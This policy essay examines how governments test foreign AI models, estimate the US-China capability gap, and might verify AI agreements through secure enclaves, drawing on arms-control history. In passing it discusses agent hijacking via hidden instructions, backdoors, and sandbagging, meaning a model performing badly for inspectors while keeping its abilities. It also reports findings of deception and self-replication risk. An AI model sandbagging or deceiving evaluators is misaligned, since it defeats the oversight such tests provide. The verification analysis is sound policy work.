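More direct evidence comes from inside the industry. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Z.ai allegedly delayed its models because it had less access to advanced chips after the United States tightened rules on renting them in other Asian countries. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research institute, as saying that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers need more time to adapt their models. However, a company might blame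 a chip shortage for a delay that had other causes.

Tests would be more useful if a new restriction hit some Chinese companies harder than others. Suppose Z.ai lost access to rented American chips and its lag grew from six months to nine, while the lag of a company using Chinese chips grew from eight months to nine. The second company's one-month increase would roughly match how much Z.ai's lag would have grown without the restriction. Analysts could then reasonably attribute the other two months of Z.ai's increase to the loss of chips, unless something else had also affected the two companies differently.

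Even measurements of Chinese models might not decide US policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia led to a bipartisan push in Congress for tighter export controls. One of Nvidia's customers was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lawmakers can conclude that the government is enforcing its rules badly without measuring Chinese models.

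### Deciding who may use a foreign model

Test results can also help a government or company decide whether to use a foreign model. CAISI cannot issue regulations, but Steptoe expects CAISI's findings could lead other bodies to do so. NIST says CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. These evaluations are for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI tools.

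An agency deciding whether to use a foreign model learns most from tests that resemble the intended use. An agency that wanted a model to read email could test whether hidden instructions would hijack it. The agency might reject a model that often failed, or limit it to work that involved no outside data. An agency translating its own public leaflets would have less reason to test for hijacking and more reason to check for political bias.

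Results can change quickly between models, so tests of one Chinese model may be a poor guide to another. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. In 2026, none of the public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, worked. When an automated system developed attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones.

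Senator Tom Cotton wants government agencies and contractors banned from using Chinese models. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he argues that Chinese developers may have hidden backdoors in their models and that "auditing produces limited assurances". He is right that audits are limited, because testers can't try every input that might trigger a backdoor. Tests can therefore give stronger grounds for rejecting a model than for approving it.

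A ban would protect agencies even from backdoors that no test could find. But it would also exclude safe models and would not address similar flaws in American ones. A ban makes the most sense for military or intelligence work, where one backdoor could do enormous harm. It is harder to justify for, say, a contractor who uses a Chinese model to sort public documents on an offline computer.

CNAS has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model's release, according to Huxiu. The assessment would cover flaws such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The government's cybersecurity agency would issue alerts, and a new centre would share information about threats. Faster results would help buyers, many of whom try a new model immediately. But the preliminary test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking and came out seven days after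 the model's launch, and CAISI's fuller report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release. A 72-hour assessment would probably have to be a few automated tests, and readers might mistake a clean result for approval.

Private companies can also ignore a warning. In the 30 days before October 8, 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. China Daily reports that it processed about 85 trillion tokens there. The traffic shows that official criticism of DeepSeek's earlier models had not driven developers away, though data from one service can't show that most companies prefer DeepSeek. Developers may care more about price, and CNAS found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on such platforms.

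A government might also want to restrict a model because of how its developer made it. The Straits Times reports that Chinese models face possible American bans over allegations of distillation. Hijacking tests are irrelevant to that charge, because a model could be safe to use even if its developer copied its abilities from a competitor's model.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have tested American models too. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the city's government, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. It covers American and Chinese models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The laboratory had developed the underlying framework with Concordia AI, a private organisation.

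The researchers examined seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and harmful cooperation between AI systems. They considered where someone might deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They also used two kinds of threshold. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a "red line" means development or use should stop.

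No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical dangers. They called for collective action to reduce the risks.

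This method resembles OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more than CAISI's comparisons, because it is meant to show how much caution a model needs rather than which country is ahead. That makes it a better basis for shared safety rules but less useful for judging export controls. The reassuring result on hacking is out of date, since the test came nine months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The laboratory's link to the state could make foreign readers suspicious, as CAISI's does, but the laboratory applied the same thresholds to both countries' models, which should reduce that concern.

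Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring platform, launched in November 2025, that compares Chinese, American and European models. It covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. It scores a model's abilities separately from its safety, which matters because a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with good ones.

Chinese experts also compare the two countries' models. The state-run newspaper China Daily quotes Yu Xiaohui as saying that Chinese models are broadly comparable to foreign ones in basic abilities and can be better at tasks in Chinese, but are weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use. This roughly matches CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on mathematics questions and poorly on long practical tasks. Their agreement is better evidence than either view alone because the two sides have opposite national loyalties.

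American evaluations look more threatening from China. The Chinese introduction to the CNAS report, published in Huxiu, calls it the product of confrontational thinking and a tool for lobbying the American government to suppress China. It advises readers to approach the report critically, as a guide to how Americans think. The report gives some grounds for this view, because it also recommends that allies act together to limit the spread of Chinese AI.

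### Why estimates of the gap differ

By late 2026, estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI ranged from almost nothing to about a year. Many could all be accurate because they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | 3% | The best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench |
| Stanford University, in China Daily | 2.7% | The best models of each country in March 2026 |
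| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily | 2–3 months | The general standard of Chinese and American models, in his judgement |
| Mozilla, in Ahmed | 3–6 months | Open-weight models and the frontier in September 2026 |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months | Open-weight and closed models at hacking |
| Epoch AI, in Ahmed | 6–7 months | Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Ahmed | Up to 9 months | A possible future gap |
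| CNAS, in Huxiu | 3–12 months | Chinese and American capabilities in general |

China Daily calculated its 3% figure by dividing the difference between the two models' LiveBench scores, 83.4 for Anthropic's and 81.1 for DeepSeek's, by the higher score. These scores are averages over all tasks, so easy tasks that both models solve can make the gap look small. If 80 of every 100 tasks were that easy, DeepSeek's model would have solved only 1.1 of the remaining 20 and Anthropic's 3.4, about three times as many.

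The same calculation gives a very different result on another set of tests. Ahmed reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, or 28% lower. The index had recently added harder material, including a test of how often a model makes things up, and Fable 5.2 was newer than the models in the LiveBench comparison. Even so, most of the difference between 3% and 28% probably comes from the choice of tests.

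A percentage also depends heavily on the latest release, so it is likely to go out of date quickly. The LiveBench gap was still about 9% in May, before DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Stanford's 2.7% dates from March, before American models improved sharply in April.

Zhang estimates that the gap is two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough, based on his judgement of model generations. He may know more about Chinese developers than most outsiders do, but others can't repeat his judgement as they could a test. CNAS avoids false precision by giving a range of three to twelve months, but this is too wide to be of much use for deciding how much time defenders have.

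UK AISI's figure is narrower because it covers only one kind of ability. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons roughly coincided in July because the best open-weight models were Chinese. But Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private, and the American company Thinking Machines releases open-weight models. If the best Chinese model were closed, a study of open-weight models could overstate China's lag.

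The figure that Ahmed attributes to Epoch AI measures the gap between one pair of models. He thinks the gap has probably grown since then because of newer American models such as Fable 5.2. He predicts it could reach nine months if better defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further, but he gives no calculation. The nine-month figure is therefore not evidence that Chinese AI had already fallen that far behind.

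UK AISI's figure is the most useful of these for defenders because it measures the threat they face. A company choosing a model for everyday questions might reasonably give more weight to LiveBench. None of the estimates is a good measure of how export controls have affected China, and an official who wanted one would also need evidence about chips.

### When the models are out of reach

All of these tests require access to a foreign model, which a government doesn't have while the developer uses the model only internally. If a Chinese company kept a model private for four months before releasing it, and American companies released theirs immediately, a lag measured as eight months would really be four. The U.S. House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan therefore recommends collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects that affect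 national security, in addition to testing models.

Closed models are harder to test even when they are for sale. An American testing Qwen 4 would have to reveal their questions to Alibaba, and could not easily tell whether a political answer came from the model or from a filter around it.

Developers can also block foreign users. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control. Chinese testers can still download American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, but those are not the strongest American models. The testers might reach closed models through accounts in other countries, but they could lose access halfway through a test.

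Government rules may add to these obstacles. In October 2026, the Trump administration had a new framework for AI models but had not published it. One unanswered question, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect even UK AISI, which depends on American companies for access to models before release.

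If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights and blocked foreign customers, other governments could keep testing the models they had already downloaded. Those tests would help them defend against attackers, who could also keep using those models. But they could estimate the abilities of newer models only by assuming that Chinese progress had continued at its earlier pace.

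## Why a state would let its models be tested, or refuse

A state that wants to test a rival's closed or internal models generally needs the rival's permission. The rival must decide whether the benefits of a test outweigh the risk of revealing secrets.

### What the tested state gains

A government that is keeping an agreement to slow down AI development has a good reason to accept tests, because a rival that wrongly suspects it of racing may start racing too. But a test also reveals some of its secrets, so an honest government might still refuse. A refusal looks less suspicious when the government would lose more by revealing them.

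Let *x* be how far a state has exceeded the agreed pace, from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely as far as its rival knows. The rival retaliates in proportion to the *x* it believes in. A test reveals *x* exactly, but costs the tested state *k* in lost secrets. States below some cutoff *c* accept the test and those above it refuse. The rival assumes that any state that refuses is at the average for that group, (c + 100) / 2. A state exactly at the cutoff does equally badly either way, so

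c + k = (c + 100) / 2

and therefore c = 100 − 2k. If secrets cost nothing, every state accepts, because a refusal would look like an admission of the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If *k* is 20, states up to 60 accept, and the rival assumes 80 for any that refuses. If *k* is 50 or more, nobody accepts and a refusal tells the rival nothing. A method of testing that protected secrets better would therefore make a refusal harder to excuse. The calculation assumes that the test works, since a state that could pass off a weaker model would be happy to accept.

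A government may also let another state test its models to get the same access in return. This trade would be uneven between the United States and China. Americans can already download many of the best Chinese models, while the strongest American models are closed and their developers block Chinese users. The United States may therefore see little to gain from a swap unless it wants to test China's internal models.

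Even talks about safety can produce intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value such talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a reason to take part, but officials in Beijing could reasonably decide to say little because of it.

Companies have a commercial reason to accept tests, because a government can make testing a condition of selling in its market. A test might also help a developer answer an accusation. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese company that thought this unfair could invite testers from a country its customers trusted.

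However, the company's interests may differ from its government's. The company collects the revenue from a foreign market, but the whole country could suffer if a rival's military obtained the model. The government might therefore forbid a test that the company would accept.

### What it could lose

Losing the model's weights would do the most harm. Anyone who copied them would have the full result of the training, could remove the safeguards, and could keep the copy indefinitely, so developers are careful with them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals*, a paper from Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several testing organisations, that some evaluators work directly with weights, but that these are mostly people with close ties to the developer. They know of no outside tester who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep the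 test questions secret.

A test can also expose weaknesses. Inspectors who found a way to hijack a model could report it to the developer or keep it for later use. An ally would probably report it, but a rival might report some of its discoveries and withhold the most useful, and the tested state could not tell how many it had withheld. This would matter most for a model used in hospitals, government offices or military planning.

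Finally, a test could help the rival's research. The model's answers to hard problems are useful training data, and the test also shows which settings and tools the developer uses to get the model's best scores. Even knowing that an approach works could save the rival months of failed experiments.

The inspectors also have secrets to protect. Their questions about biological weapons could reveal what their government knows about making such weapons, and a list of simulated attacks could show which attacks it fears. Because each side needs protection from the other, the problem is harder than guarding a model from an ordinary customer.

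### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and two states could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring keeps states from agreeing to limit arms. Each side has to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it gain a military advantage. If showing compliance takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account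 for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

In Iraq, UN inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed to know which buildings mattered and who guarded them. The same information could help an attacker, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq, including security service sites. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

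Some monitoring reveals little beyond whether a state is complying. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers. Each could count the other's launchers by satellite without entering its territory. Satellites cannot measure what a model can do, so an agreement about AI capability would need more intrusive methods. The table shows what inspectors would gain from each kind of access and what the tested state would expose.

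| Access | What inspectors learn | What the tested state exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A score on fixed questions | A minimum for the model's ability | Roughly how capable the model is |
| The model's full answers | Whether refusals or odd mistakes lowered the score | Training data for a rival's model |
| Permission to train the model further | More about any ability it is hiding | Ways around its safeguards |
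| A copy of the weights | Whatever unlimited testing can find | The model itself |
| Records of training and computing use | Whether a better model may exist elsewhere | Research methods and computing resources |

A score alone is weak evidence of compliance. Inspectors who suspect sandbagging would want to train the model, and those who suspect a secret project would want the records. Both requests are reasonable, but each gives the tested state another reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore suggests that two rivals could both want a slowdown and still fail to agree on how to check it.

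Negotiators could respond by choosing a rule that is easier to check, or by finding a way to answer the inspectors' question without revealing anything else. A score out of 400 has 401 possible values, so it carries less than nine bits of information. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill about a terabyte, at one byte per parameter. In principle, inspectors could learn the score and almost nothing else about the model.

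### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In a 1974 treaty, they agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad.

Seismologists estimated an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its seismic magnitude *m*, using a formula of the form

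m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The value of *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so anyone who used the Nevada value for a Soviet explosion would overestimate its size. If *b* is 0.75, an error of 0.3 in *a* multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal explosion of 100 kilotons would then appear to be an illegal one of 250 kilotons.

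In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Soviet scientists took part in a test in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists in one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. The Americans favoured a method that used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the rate at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was, so nobody had to look inside the bomb.

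In 1990, the two governments signed new rules that allowed such measurements at larger tests. The host could fit devices that stopped the visitors' equipment from picking up signals about the bomb's design. The treaty came into force that December.

The experiment settled a dispute about methods before anyone had to use them to judge compliance. Rivals could do the same for AI by running the agreed tests on an open-weight model and finding out why any scores differed, much as the cable let the two sides calibrate their seismographs.

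A model's test score is not enough for an AI agreement, although measuring the yield was enough for the nuclear treaty. The treaty limited the explosion itself, so a state that set off a smaller bomb for the visitors was still within the limit that day. A model that performs badly for visitors may keep all its abilities and use them the next morning.

### A test inside a secure enclave

The closest equivalent to the cable may be a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data inside. Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their data from the company that owns the computers. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other can share one:

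1. The developer collects the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the inspectors collect their questions and scoring code. Each can give the other a mock version, so that the two sets of code will fit together.
2. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave's hardware and software record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the original. The chip signs these hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
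4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the signed report, which stops anyone from reusing an old one.
5. The developer sends the weights and the inspectors send the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Both also send their code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both have approved.
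7. The enclave runs the model on the questions and calculates the score. It releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. When it shuts down, it destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

A hash is useful only if both sides know what software it represents. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get an exact copy, with the same hash. One honest person who got a different hash could then expose a substitution.

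Either side may also want to hide some of its code. The developer's code could contain trade secrets, but the inspectors would worry that hidden instructions might copy their questions. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out the sensitive parts if those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list could include functions that add or multiply arrays of numbers, but none that send data over a network. The inspectors can hide parts of their scoring code under the same rule.

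#### Matching the tested model with the deployed one

Hashes could also show whether the tested model is the one in use. The enclave would hash the weights it loaded and sign the result, and the machines that serve the public would do the same. If the hashes matched, inspectors would know that the weights were identical. They would also need to compare hashes of the filters and other software around the model.

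This works only if the deployed machines can produce a trustworthy hash. If the developer tells inspectors which hash belongs to the deployed model, they are relying on its honesty again. An innocent change, such as storing the weights at lower precision, would also produce a different hash, so the developer would have to register that version and perhaps let inspectors test it separately. Inspectors would get no hash at all from a secret model on undeclared machines.

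The signed hashes in Trask and colleagues' system identify the software in the enclave, but they do not establish that the model tested there is the one Google's customers use. An agreement between rivals would probably require extending the method to verify that match.

### Two pilots

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined. UK AISI supplied biology questions and the code to run them, and Anthropic supplied a model. Once the questions, code and model were in a secure enclave, the test took less than two hours. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved.

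The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions came from a public collection. Trask and colleagues add that the test used only five rows of it. The system was designed to hide the questions from Anthropic and the weights from UK AISI, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The trial showed that a company and a foreign government could agree on a test and run it together. It did little to test the protection, since nobody had a reason to steal the model or the questions.

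The later pilot, which Trask and colleagues report in *Double Blind Evals*, involved real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, evaluated the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute used the same approach with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

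Google kept its weights and some of its code secret from the testers, and the testers kept their questions secret from Google. But AVERI received the model's encrypted answers, not just a score, and then decrypted and judged them. That was sensible for a safety test, because people may need to read an answer to decide whether it is harmful, but a rival state would be less willing to hand over full answers from its best model.

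Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. Google's model relied on some proprietary software that the project could not replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only functions on the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild exact copies of the enclave's operating system, because each build used private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and checked the report that was meant to show what was running.

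Google was therefore the developer, the owner of the computers and part of the system for checking them. AVERI had little reason to think Google would abuse this position to steal a few safety questions. Chinese inspectors testing an American model before deciding whether to resume a race would probably trust the developer less.

The pilot also used only one graphics chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights at one byte each, and all of them would have to share the protected system securely. Trask and colleagues plan to work on this. They estimate that the system slows computing by less than 5%, and think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

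Review would be particularly slow in a serious test of a rival. Inspectors trying to bring out a model's full ability change their prompts and tools as they learn, and under this system the other side could examine every change to the code and refuse any of them. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's projects have so far let the model's owner reject any question, and they suggest laws that would compel companies to cooperate with important research. Rival states would instead have to specify in their agreement which changes inspectors could make without asking.

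Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. That conclusion is reasonable for many commercial audits but too strong for a contest between great powers, where the attacker may have billions of dollars and direct access to the machine.

### Why present chips may not be enough

An enclave still requires trust. Trask and colleagues explain that its guarantees fail if the company that runs the computers and the company that made the chips work together against a user. Customers can usually assume that two large companies will not conspire to read their data, but a government could order both companies to do so.

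The pilot ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. All three companies are American. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that none of them had given the US government a secret key or signed a false report. An American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is also secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one of them. But that offers less protection against a state that can pressure the manufacturer.

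Attackers may not need the manufacturer's help. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, university researchers put a probe between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise patterns and extract the keys used to sign reports. Someone with such a key could produce a valid-looking report for an enclave that did not exist. The attack worked against Intel TDX, the protection the Gemini pilot relied on.

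The researchers needed physical access to the server. Most cloud customers can reasonably hope that nobody in the data centre is probing the memory, but a state testing its rival's model on the rival's premises can't. Manufacturers may fix this weakness, but the rival would have a strong incentive to look for another and keep it secret.

### Inspectors or a shared data centre

The two sides could rely less on the chips by controlling who gets near them, for example by sending inspectors to the developer's data centre. The weights would stay in the country, and the inspectors could watch the staff load the model, look at other machines and talk to engineers. But the host would own the building and everything in it, so it could have tampered with the equipment before the inspectors arrived. The host would also worry that the inspectors were using the visit to study the rest of the site.

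Alternatively, the two governments could build a data centre that neither controlled alone. It might be in a third country, with guards from both sides. They could buy more chips than they needed, choose at random which ones to install, and take the rest apart to look for tampering. These precautions would make physical attacks like TEE.fail much harder. The centre could be small, since running one model takes far less computing power than training it.

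The tested state would still have to send its model's weights, its most valuable file, abroad, and an undetected flaw could let someone steal them. A strict limit on outgoing data would help. If the centre let out no more than one megabyte per test, a thief would need about a million tests to get a terabyte of weights through that channel. Guards would have to make sure there was no other way to get the weights out, such as carrying them out on a disk.

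Testers at a shared centre would see only the model they were sent, but visiting inspectors could look for others. It would make sense to combine the two, with testers examining the model at the centre and inspectors collecting hashes from the machines that were supposed to be running it. The tested state would still have to let inspectors in, but it would expose less than if they did all their work at its site.

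### Tests that governments have already arranged

Most existing arrangements involve allies or markets. In November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

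In their first joint exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to make things up. They mainly wanted to learn how to get comparable results from different testers. Rival states would need to calibrate their tests in a similar way, and the exercise didn't require anyone to give others access to a closed model. UK AISI goes further by testing closed American models, but it depends on agreements with companies from a friendly country.

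The EU can now apply more pressure. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models. It can do this to check whether a developer is complying, if the developer's documents don't show that, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

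An American or Chinese developer may accept a European test to avoid a fine or the loss of the European market. That is a form of consent, but it comes from the company, not from its government, and it depends on the company wanting European customers. The law does not cover a model that a state develops only for its own military.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, have talked about AI several times in 2026 but have not announced any plan to test each other's models. In May, around President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. It is easier to cooperate on this than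 on a slowdown, because both governments can guard against such groups without giving up their own progress. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by September 24, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), though their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. The next day, after another summit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

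In public remarks on November 10, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected them to discuss how to keep the technology subject to human judgement.

States can exchange testing practices without testing each other's models. American and Chinese officials, for example, might explain to each other how they check whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Each side would still have to trust the other's results, but the exchange could be useful because the two countries can't interpret each other's scores until they understand how the tests work. It would also reveal fewer secrets than mutual testing, although a detailed explanation could help a developer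 prepare its models to pass.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a two-day summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account does not mention model testing.

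Trump gave a more ambitious description. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The following day he told reporters that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. His position is also unclear because he had said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

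The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this appeared in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide what counts as a major operation or how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

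Model tests would be of limited use for checking that promise, even if both countries allowed them. Inspectors could test whether a model requests human approval in simulated crises, but an army could connect the same model to software that grants approval automatically. Inspectors would need to see the command systems and the procedures around them. A military would be especially reluctant to show these to a rival, so Coe and Vaynman's problem would be even harder to solve than with a test of the model alone.
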